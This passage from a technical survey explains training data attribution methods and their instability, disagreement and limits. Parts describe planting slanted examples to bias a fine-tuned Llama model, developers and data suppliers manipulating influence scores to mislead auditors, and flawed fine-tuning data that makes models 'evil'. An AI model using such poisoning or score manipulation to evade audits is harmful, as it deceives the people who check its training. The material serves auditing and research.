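Which of the two questions to ask depends on the user's purpose. A person contesting a decision needs an explanation of the model that made it, while a company choosing data for its next model needs to know what usually happens. The question about one model is not fully definite, because the same model without a given photograph never existed, and to say what it would have been like, we have to decide which random details of training to keep. MAGIC keeps all of them, which is a reasonable convention, but the answer may then depend on an arbitrary random seed.

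Some instability is a defect under either question. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard found that small changes to the damping constant changed influence-function scores a lot, even though the constant is a setting of the explanation method and the model stays the same. The reinforcement-learning verdict has the same kind of defect, since it changed with a fresh sample of text.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the question also depends on what the investigator can access. Someone who has the training algorithm can retrain and measure what each example contributes. Someone with checkpoints can trace an example's effect through one run. An outsider who has only the finished model and the training data, perhaps from a public site such as Hugging Face, cannot determine what an example contributed during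 training, but can still ask how sensitive the finished model is to it.

To measure this sensitivity, Wei and colleagues propose training the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and comparing the results. The comparison cancels the effect of the extra training, and averaging over several random data orders reduces the noise. They tested how well methods that need less computation approximate the result on tabular, image and text data. Gradient dot products and cosines were sometimes very accurate at first, but became less accurate as the further training continued. Influence functions kept their accuracy longer, but never matched the best accuracy of the simpler scores.

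### Averages and distributions

If the aim is to explain the training procedure, one remedy is to average the scores over many runs. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard averaged scores within two separate groups of 20 networks and compared the results. For the digits, averaging raised the overlap between the top tenths above that for single networks, from 68% to 93% for representer points, from 62% to 89% for gradient cosine, and from 62% to 82% for TracIn with checkpoints. Averaging 20 runs was evidently not enough for influence functions, which stayed at 29%, or for leave-one-out retraining, which reached only 26%.

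A steady list can also be wrong. In a second test, they planted a small mark on some training images and changed their labels, so that these images should be the most influential for marked test images. On the handwritten letters, only the two versions of TracIn and gradient cosine picked out the marked training images. Representer points failed, though they were among the steadiest methods. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar warning about gradient cosine, whose scores were much steadier than the effects they were meant to estimate. When the initial parameters varied, its average p-value for the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the real effects.

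Averaging has a further drawback, which is that two examples can have the same average effect and differ in everything else. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to ask how removing an example would change the whole range of models that training might produce. They define several kinds of influence, including:

- mean influence, the change in the average output;
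- variance influence, the change in how much the outputs vary between runs;
- Wasserstein influence, which measures how far apart the two distributions of outputs are.

In a small regression task, one training point had the largest mean influence and another had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the networks disagree much more. An ordinary list would rank that point low, even though it is a large part of why separate runs agree.

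The straightforward way to measure these quantities is to train many models without the example, and to repeat this for every example. To avoid this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models once on all the data. They then shift each model's parameters by the predicted effect of removing an example, which an influence function can supply, and compare the outputs before and after. They prove that the result of differentiating through training converges to the influence function if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the model settles at a local minimum, among other conditions. Their proof doesn't require the loss to be shaped like a single bowl, which Koh and Liang's proof assumed. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, predictions from influence functions and from differentiating through training reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

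Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the poor retraining results, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so it takes many runs to see the change. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.02 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. It would take about 200 runs with the example and 200 without it before the average difference was twice its standard error. Most of the tests that found low correlations used far fewer runs.

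The defence convincingly explains why those tests are hard to interpret. It is less useful to someone with one model and one list, because an example whose effect takes 400 runs to detect is a weak explanation for any single prediction.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues account for the noise in their definition of influence. A training example is influential if we can reliably tell, from a model's behaviour on the test example, whether the model was trained on all the data or on all the data except that training example. If we can't, the training example's effect is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

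We can make two kinds of mistake: guessing that the example was absent when it was present, with probability α, and guessing that it was present when it was absent, with probability β. A stricter rule lowers one and raises the other. When both distributions are normal with the same spread, a single number describes the whole trade-off:

*μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)*

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the distance μ between the two distributions is about 2.5 standard deviations. With both at 50%, which is no better than guessing, μ is zero.

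In general, no single number can rank examples when training is random. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will train only once should remove the first, while someone who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second. But they also prove that the trade-off approaches the normal case when training consists of many similar steps, which makes ranking by μ reasonable.

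Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of runs, so the f-INE method uses the steps of one run instead. At many points during training, it computes how well the test gradient matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, and of another batch that doesn't. It tries every threshold for telling the two sets of numbers apart and keeps the μ with the largest absolute value. It also subtracts the corresponding numbers computed with an auxiliary model, to make the results from successive steps less dependent on one another.

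Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a set of instructions, then fine-tuned the model on it. The model's negative answers rose by 40% on Biden and 60% on abortion. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient cosines over checkpoints. The top 20% of a random ranking would contain about 20% of them.

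One planted example was a short, only slightly cynical story about Biden's childhood. f-INE scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS scored it 0.04 and missed it. The collections with and without the story had almost the same average gradient match, but only one of them contained a few unusually strong matches.

Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS. This figure may overstate the improvement because it is based on each example's standard deviation divided by the size of its average score, which makes scores near zero look very unstable. f-INE tends to avoid such scores because it keeps the largest μ it finds. It also measures whether an example stands out over the course of one run, which is a plausible substitute for measuring variation between runs directly. The better recovery of planted examples is stronger evidence for f-INE, though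 if recovery was close to 60%, the top fifth of the list still missed more than a third of them.

### A second method, a second list

Even with the model fixed, two methods may give different lists. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, published a comparison of 12 methods for language models. They sorted the methods into four families by the information each one uses:

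- gradients, either raw, scaled to equal length, adjusted for the training algorithm or adjusted for curvature;
- the model's internal activations or attention patterns;
- text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, from separate models;
- shared words.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations. The full rankings agreed moderately at best within a family of methods and little across families. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based ones. This pattern was stable across models and tasks, so it is unlikely to result from the choice of a particular model or task.

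Schoenegger and Roth also tried a more forgiving measure. For pairs of documents, they checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families, and across families it passed 65% only for word overlap paired with embeddings. High accuracy means that one method's scores carry information about the other's order. The two lists may still not match, because the predictor is fitted separately for each test example and could learn to reverse a ranking.

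The scores from curvature-adjusted gradients predicted the pairwise order of the other gradient methods well, but the full rankings had a negligible correlation. A reader who switched from plain gradients to an influence function could therefore see a very different list, even though both methods start from the same gradients.

To see what four of the methods treat as similar, Schoenegger and Roth read documents that each one placed close together. Word overlap often grouped documents that shared a prompt template. Gradients, activations and embeddings tended to group documents by the kind of answer, and sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests beside answers about the date when a model's knowledge ends. Some disagreement is to be expected because the methods use different notions of relevance. Only the gradient methods try to estimate how training on a document changes the loss.

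One method may therefore be right even when others disagree with it, and retraining can sometimes show which one. In *MathaMAGICal*'s experiments, MAGIC's predictions closely matched the results of retraining over short stretches of training, while the gradient dot product at a single checkpoint had a correlation near zero with those results. Methods can also agree and be wrong, because two methods built from the same gradients can share the same errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, influence functions and gradient dot products gave strongly related scores, but neither method's average scores correlated with the real effects of removing training examples.

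A list can also be stable across runs without matching the list from another method. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) makes this point about models that learn to handle tables by training on synthetic tasks. Across seeds and checkpoints, the stability of task rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for activation similarity. Influence functions were the most stable method here but among the least stable in K and Søgaard's experiments, so a method's stability may not carry over to another kind of model. Adding up the scores of all tasks from the same generating process raised the four figures to 0.91, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.72, so it may be slightly safer to say which kind of data mattered than which example.

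### When someone has a stake in the scores

If different methods and seeds give different lists, the person who computes the explanation can choose among them. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim and not report the others. A developer could play down a disputed source this way without altering the model or any score.

A developer could also change the model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied a party that both trains a model and computes the influence scores. They used simple classifiers on top of fixed image features and tried to move randomly chosen training images to the top of a ranking by influence on a whole test set. They succeeded for 64% of the chosen images on CIFAR-10, 88% on a dataset of pets and 74% on a dataset of everyday objects, while losing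 at most 3% accuracy. In a separate test on tables of personal data, manipulated scores changed the fairness of models that relied on them by up to 16%.

The scores in this scenario are calculated honestly and correctly describe the developer's model, but the developer trained the model to produce those scores. The difference between explaining a model and explaining a training procedure therefore matters in practice. "This photograph was highly influential" can be true of the delivered model and false of nearly every model that ordinary training on the same data would have produced.

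Yadav and colleagues prove that the manipulation cannot move some training examples up the list, whatever the model's parameters are. They also show that an auditor who can submit test examples can detect made-up scores, because genuine influence scores follow a mathematical pattern. A manipulated model's scores also fit this pattern, so detecting the manipulation would require access to the training process or its records. The paper's experiments covered only simple models, so they don't show how easy it would be to manipulate a large network this way.

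Data suppliers may also have a stake if their payment depends on the scores. Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* that suppliers could inflate their compensation by at least 200% with one kind of manipulation and by 185% to 643% with another. The second exploits a known weakness of the lists, that outliers tend to rank high.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found a similar problem when participants such as hospitals train one model together but keep their data private. A single participant could greatly inflate its measured contribution, reducing most honest participants' shares, while the model's accuracy stayed within its normal variation. Good test accuracy is therefore no evidence that the credit is fair. These scores rate whole participants instead of single examples, but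 they serve the same purposes of payment and accountability.

One response is to make scores checkable. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes protocols that let a party with little computing power verify scores computed by a more powerful one. The verifier checks whether the scores predict the model's behaviour nearly as well as the best possible scores of the same linear form, without computing those best scores. This could expose careless or invented attributions. It would help against a manipulated model only if the verifier and the developer had also agreed on how to train it. Otherwise, the scores could pass the check even if the developer had chosen a training procedure to produce them.

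The training data, training code and random seeds are much more useful to an auditor than a finished list. An auditor who has them can choose the method before seeing any results, retrain the model with new seeds, and look for examples that keep their place in the list. A customer who receives only a prediction and five training examples can do none of this, and has to trust the developer's choice of model, seed and method as well as the scores.

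## Do the listed examples share the reason for the prediction?

Suppose a language model completes "Warsaw is the capital of" with "Poland", and a reader sees a list of proponents for that answer. The reader could take the list to mean that these texts changed the answer, that they resemble the question, or that they contain the fact the model relied on. Each of these claims can be true without the others. The sentence "Poland's government met in its capital, Warsaw" contains the fact, but removing it may change nothing if a thousand other sentences contain the fact too. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" resembles the question but does not contain the fact. A report on Polish exports does neither, but it may make "Poland" a slightly more likely next word in many contexts.

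Retraining a model without an example shows whether the example changed the prediction, and comparing inputs or network features shows whether the example resembles the test example. Researchers can check whether an example contains the reason for the prediction only if they already know the reason, which is rare with real models. They therefore use stand-ins for the reason, such as the class of an image, a sentence that states a fact, or a grammatical pattern that they can delete from the training data.

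### The right class and the right subclass

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed minimal tests for explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar pictures in the training data were cats". In the identical-class test, the top training example must have the label that the model predicted, so a picture of a dog would fail as an explanation for "cat".

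The identical-subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly sorted the classes of a dataset into two new classes, A and B, and trained a model to tell A from B. If cats and frogs both landed in A, the top example for a cat should be another cat, not a frog. Because the grouping is random, cats and frogs may have little in common that separates A from B. An example from the same subclass is therefore more likely to share the reason for the prediction, though the test doesn't check this directly.

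They also used a model-randomization test, which compares the ranking from a trained model with that from a model with random parameters. If the two are nearly the same, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned. The table gives average results over image, text and tabular datasets.

| Method | Depends on the trained model? | Top example in the right class | Top example in the right subclass |
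|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance between last-hidden-layer features | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine of features from all hidden layers | Not reliably | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Only gradient cosine did well on all three tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explanations by similar examples. The influence function failed mostly because of the outliers described earlier. On CIFAR-10, it repeatedly returned the few training images with extremely large gradients, whatever their class.

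The class tests measure whether an explanation looks plausible, not whether it is true. Hanawa and colleagues defend the tests because people who see an apparently illogical explanation may stop trusting a model even when it is right. But dog pictures were among the most helpful images, by estimated influence, when Koh and Liang's network recognised a fish, and they would fail the identical-class test. The distance between inputs, which doesn't depend on the model, also did about as well as relative influence on the subclass test. So a method can find examples that look like good reasons without measuring anything about why the model made its prediction.

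Gradient cosine also has an advantage in the identical-class test because the label is part of the score. Hanawa and colleagues show this for logistic regression, where:

*cosine of the gradients = (cosine of the error vectors) × (cosine of the inputs)*

An error vector lists the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class. Suppose a model gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.8 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fish". With "cat" as the target, the error vector is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training photograph labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the error vector (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and its cosine with the test photograph's error vector is 0.96. A training photograph labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 has the error vector (0.1, −0.4, 0.3), and its cosine with the test vector is −0.24.

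Two examples with the same label cannot have a negative cosine between their error vectors, because the entries for each class have the same sign, while examples with different labels often do. This pushes examples from the predicted class up the list regardless of what the pictures show. In a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine of the error vectors alone was no better than chance at finding the right subclass, so the subclass results are more informative. In those results, gradient cosine still chose an example from the wrong subclass about a quarter of the time.

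### Why last-layer scores mostly recover the label

The same split explains a weakness of scores computed from a network's last layer. Many researchers use only this layer to save computation. It works like a logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers, so the gradient dot product for the last layer is:

*last-layer score = (error vector of the training example · error vector of the test example) × (features of the training example · features of the test example)*

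The earlier layers turn cats that look very different into features that the last layer can treat alike. The better they do this, the less the second factor varies among training cats. The first factor, which depends on the label and on how badly the model fits the example, then decides most of the ranking. The list can end up being badly fitted training examples with the right label, from which a reader learns little beyond the prediction itself.

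Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found evidence of this in a small convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic. The average cosine between the gradients of different articles was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. Yeh and colleagues describe the later layers as containing "shared logic", because different examples use the same parameters in similar ways.

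Shared parameters also produce large scores that cancel out. If half of the training examples push a parameter up and half push it down, the parameter hardly moves, but each example is still scored as helpful or harmful for its push. The clearest case was the network's bias terms, constants that it adds whatever the input. They made up 102 of its 21,222 parameters, not counting word embeddings. Over training they moved less than a fifth as far as the other weights, yet their gradients added up to slightly more. When the TracIn scores left out the bias terms, the lists better predicted what happened when Yeh and colleagues removed examples and retrained.

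They ran the same removal test with scores from each layer. Removing the top proponents according to the first layer lowered the network's output for the correct class by 0.077, averaged over several list lengths, while using the last layer's scores lowered it by only 0.016. Removing opponents should have raised the output, but it rose by 0.045 with the first layer's scores and fell by 0.032 with the last layer's.

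Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend computing TracIn on the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model. The score is a sum over the words that the two texts share, but it reflects more than matching words. The gradient for each word passes back through all the later layers, so it depends on the word's context and on how much the word matters to the prediction. On three language classification tasks, this version did 4 to 10 times better in removal tests than methods that used the last layer. They caution that the result may not hold if only the last layer was trained on the task, or if the model generates text.

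### Influential texts and texts that state the fact

A language model that generates text has no small set of classes to check, so researchers have often checked whether the listed examples include texts that state the fact in the answer. Keyword search has been hard to beat on this test. The usual baseline is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, without using the model.

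Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts that were new to it, BM25 found the relevant training texts better than TracIn did. Grosse and colleagues read the top-ranked texts for their language models and concluded that the scores mostly followed surface features, although larger models seemed to give more abstract matches.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, BM25 was again better than their method, TrackStar, at finding passages that state the fact, but one more training step on TrackStar's top passages raised the probability of the right answer. These results are compatible because a text can make an answer more likely without stating it, and a text that states a fact may have little effect on a model that has already been trained on it many times.

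Ruis and colleagues (2025) used influence functions on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found that, for factual questions, documents supporting the answer appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they also used influence to argue that models learn to reason from procedural knowledge in the training data, meaning texts that show how to carry out a task. For example, a worked solution to one equation can help a model solve another even though it doesn't contain the second equation's answer, so a search for texts containing that answer would miss it.

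In all of these studies, the researchers could check whether a text stated a fact, but they had not established that the model learned the fact from such texts.

### Removing a property and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues tried to close this gap with a controlled experiment. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on all the data and another on the data without any sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items where the first model preferred the correct sentence and the second did not. The removed sentences presumably caused this difference, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly for these items.

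They trained GPT-2 models, a small and older design, from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To reduce computation, they scored only a sample of 5 million sentences. Each grammatical pattern was as common in the sample as in the full training data. For facts, they added the sentences they had filtered out for each fact. They ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical wrong one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

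| Pattern | Correct sentence | Wrong sentence | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Words that need a negative context | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
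| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

With the same method, sentences that have the pattern can therefore make up most of the top ten for one pattern but less than a third for another. Someone with an ordinary list can't tell which case applies, because the score alone doesn't show it.

Keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, against 30.3% for the best influence method. It did about as well as the best influence method on word order after "which" and worse on the other two patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues had to define the reflexive pronoun pattern by its words, because rules based on grammar missed too many cases. Any sentence with "himself" therefore counted as a match, so a search for "himself" was certain to score perfectly. Even so, keyword search would have worked much better for a reader who wanted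 those sentences.

The facts they used were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They tested only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and they counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities for the model trained on general text, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best here.

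With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical top sentence might mention Paris but not France. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling gradients to equal length, which favours very short texts. Other top sentences contained the relation with a different entity, such as "the capital of Germany", or the phrase "capital of" with no relevant name.

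These lists may be less wrong than they look. A model can get "France" right partly because Paris and French topics occur in similar contexts, without having learned the relation as a fact. The filter also removed sentences that named only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common, so the experiment cannot show that only the sentences with both names mattered.

The facts are also a noisier test than the grammar. In the general-text experiment, the full model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have got right about 30 facts that the full model got wrong. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered model lost 261 facts and gained roughly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one entity can help with other questions by removing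 a competing wrong answer. Whatever the cause, some facts may have been lost for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences about them, and influence could not be expected to trace those losses to the sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed, and their result for words that need a negative context rests on only 33 test items. Their filter for word order after "which" was rough. In a sample they checked by hand, 38% of the sentences it selected did not have the pattern, and it missed 38% of those that did. The study's percentages are therefore better read as approximate.

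Their ranking also used a comparison between a correct sentence and a wrong one, which a normal explanation lacks. To make this comparison, someone has to know which detail matters and write a suitable alternative. The rankings were similar without the comparison for quantifiers, word order and facts, but the comparison was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative context.

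### Texts that help without containing the pattern

Many of the top sentences that lacked the pattern still looked relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", since both connect a boy with a masculine pronoun. They based this interpretation on reading the sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea by retraining.

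They trained five language models, each with about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the training sentences by relative influence. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the pattern and retrained from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences that also lacked the pattern and had matching length and word frequency.

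Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The average extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences were also specific to their pattern. Removing a pattern's own influential sentences reduced accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's influential sentences reduced it by only 0.3.

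So influence can find texts that matter even though they don't contain the pattern, and shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain which texts it finds. When Dai and colleagues instead removed the 60,000 sentences that best matched the test vocabulary by BM25, accuracy fell less than when they removed the influential sentences. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did. They more often shared part of the grammatical structure, meeting some of the conditions that define the pattern at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

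For five patterns, the data had enough sentences with the pattern itself for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 of those instead. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences without the pattern. Sentences with the pattern may not be less useful, though, because the researchers chose the 60,000 at random and left many others from which the model could still learn the pattern directly.

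The evidence is strong for large groups of sentences and weaker for a short list. The effect of removing 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the data, suggests that the reason for a prediction may be spread over thousands of texts, none of which contains it in full. It does not show that any one sentence in the group mattered. A person who reads the top ten texts to find the one that taught the model the rule may not find it, because there may be no such text.

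### Scoring examples against a concept

If an ordinary list mixes several reasons, one remedy is to choose the reason first and look for examples that support it. Concept Influence, the method from Kowal and colleagues, does this with a direction *v* in the model's activations that tracks a trait. They find such a direction by comparing activations when the model does and does not show the trait, or with a tool that splits activations into recognisable features. If *a* stands for the activations at one layer for the test input, the new target is:

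*concept score = v · a*

The gradient of this score replaces *g*_test in the influence formula. A proponent is then a training example that raises the concept score, instead of one that lowers the loss on a particular text.

In one example, Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge on someone, and it gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the influential training examples by the features these examples activated in another language model. With ordinary influence, the prominent groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they used Concept Influence with a direction for "evil" as the target, the prominent groups were about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The first set of groups reflected everything in the answer, including its incidental topics, while the second reflected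 the trait they wanted to explain.

To see whether such lists affect behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on narrow flaws like these can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, trained again, and had another language model rate the answers for traits such as "evil". In every setting they tried, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence at separating the examples that raised the trait from those that didn't. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model with a higher "evil" score than training on the whole set.

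Results on ordinary data were less clear. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, keeping only the examples that each method ranked safest. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when they kept a very small share of the data, though within the margin of error, and did better when they kept more than 10%.

A much simpler method, Vector Filter, gave the best result overall. It measures how strongly a training example activates the concept direction in the model before fine-tuning. It uses no gradients and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on all of them, and reduced the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

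Vector Filter is a similarity score that finds examples expressing the concept, whether or not training on them would change the model. This was enough for choosing data here, but when the flawed examples were mistakes in school mathematics, far removed from the trait, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful ones. The gradient-based methods were more reliable in that case, presumably because a mathematical mistake can push a model towards a trait without expressing it.

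Choosing the concept in advance makes the list easier to interpret, but the list then shows only which examples strengthen the chosen trait. If the model gave the violent answer for a reason that nobody thought to turn into a direction, Concept Influence would not reveal it.

### Similar texts shown as sources

Some systems show related training texts without estimating influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. For a passage it generates, Steerling-8B can show which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts are related.

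To find the related texts, the system averages the model's internal activations over the passage. A small network converts this average into a vector that can be compared with those a separate text-embedding model had already produced for about 11 billion pieces of training text. The system then returns the texts with the closest vectors. Estimating the effect of removing a text would require curvature calculations that Madsen and colleagues consider intractable at this scale. They call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

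This statement is clear, but a user may not notice the difference on the screen, where the training texts appear beside concept scores that have a much stronger basis. Steerling-8B computes each word's score as a sum of contributions from its concepts plus a remainder, so those contributions are exact. The training texts are not part of that sum. A text could top the list because it covers the same subject, even if the model learned nothing new from it.

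Madsen and colleagues also tested their search by looking up 1,000 texts from the collection. They report that the same text came back among the top ten 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works well, but the test did not measure whether the returned texts shaped the model's answer.

Retrieval by similarity can still help a person check a claim, since they need a source that discusses it and may not care whether the model learned the claim from that source. The distinction matters when assigning credit or blame, because the list may include people whose articles resemble the answer but had no effect on it, and may omit people whose text had a large effect.

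### Which aspect of the example mattered?

An influence score rates a whole training example, so even an accurate score doesn't show whether the example shares the reason for the prediction. Suppose a simple classifier uses two features of a photograph, whether it shows scales and whether it shows water. A test photograph of a fish in a pond shows both, so its features are (1, 1). One training photograph shows a fish on a market stall, with features (1, 0). Another shows a pond in which the fish is too small to make out, with features (0, 1). Both training photographs have the label "fish", and the model fits them equally well.

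The gradient dot product gives the two training photographs the same score because each shares one feature with the test photograph. One supports "fish" because it shows scales, the other because it shows water. A third training photograph that shows both gets twice the score, but the reader can't tell from the score how much each feature contributed. A person looking at that photograph would notice the fish and conclude that the model had learned to recognise fish, when it may have relied mostly on the water.

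Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look through top examples for a common theme may disagree, miss patterns or find what they expected. Their grouping by features is more systematic, but it depends on which features another model happens to represent. A theme shared by many influential examples may also be common in the data as a whole, so the list is worth comparing with random examples that have the same label.

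Comparing two targets can test a specific guess, as with "himself" and "herself". In the photograph example, one could compute each training example's influence on the original picture and on a copy with the water edited out, then see which examples lose most of their score. Other methods trace a score back to particular words or pixels in the training example.

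## How do these lists compare with saliency maps and other feature attributions?

Feature attributions score the parts of an input by their contribution to a prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. For a loan application, they might show that the applicant's income raised the model's output and a missed payment lowered it.

*Instance explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a set of lecture slides, compares feature attribution with training data attribution by picturing the data as a table. Feature attribution measures the effect of holding out a column, which changes the input while the model stays fixed. Training data attribution measures the effect of holding out a row, which changes the training data and so produces a different model, while the input stays fixed.

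Suppose a linear model learns to predict a number from two features, using two training examples, (2, 1) with the answer 3 and (1, −2) with the answer −1. The best fit gives each feature a weight of 1, so for the test input (1, 2) the model predicts 3. Multiplying each feature by its weight attributes 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second. Splitting the same prediction between the training examples, as the representer method does, attributes 2.4 to the first example and 0.6 to the second. Both pairs add up to 3, but neither can be worked out from the other. A thousand other training examples could have produced the same two weights, and so the same feature attribution.

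### The same techniques on rows and columns

Many methods that score training examples have counterparts that score input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) matches the two families by technique and adds a third, which scores a model's internal parts.

| Technique | Applied to the input | Applied to the training data |
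|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Occlusion, which covers a patch of the image with grey | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average an item's effect over all combinations of the others | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Take a gradient | Gradient saliency map | Gradient dot product |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients, from a blank image to the real one | TracIn, from the start of training to the end |
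| Fit a linear model to many altered versions | LIME, which hides random parts of the input | Datamodels, which leave out random parts of the data |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the families of attribution methods differ mainly in perspective. The mathematics supports this, but in practice saliency maps are much easier to check. A user can cover the highlighted pixels and run the same model again in a fraction of a second. Testing a list of training examples requires retraining the model, and the result is hard to interpret because it also depends on the random seed and other training choices.

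### Questions that only one of them can answer

A feature attribution can show which part of an input the model used. A person contesting a decision often needs to know this, and can find out without access to the training data. A list of training examples can't show it directly. For the photograph of a fish in a pond, the proponents shared either the scales or the water, but the list didn't directly show which of these the model used.

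Only the training data can show where a model learned to use a feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* gives the example of a saliency map that highlights a zebra's stripes. The map doesn't show whether the model learned about stripes from pictures of zebras or from something unrelated. Koh and Liang drew the same contrast when they introduced influence functions to deep learning. Earlier methods explained a prediction in terms of a fixed model, but Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model came from.

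Training examples can also reveal a pattern that isn't confined to one part of the test input. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models often answer yes when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". Highlighting the important words doesn't help much, because every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. An influential training pair such as "The red oak tree" and "Red oak yeah" makes the pattern easier to see, because the second sentence barely means anything but still repeats words from the first.

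A saliency map can't highlight something missing from the test image, even when its absence caused the model's error. Neither a saliency map nor a list of helpful and harmful training examples can identify examples that should have been in the training data but weren't.

### Weaknesses they share

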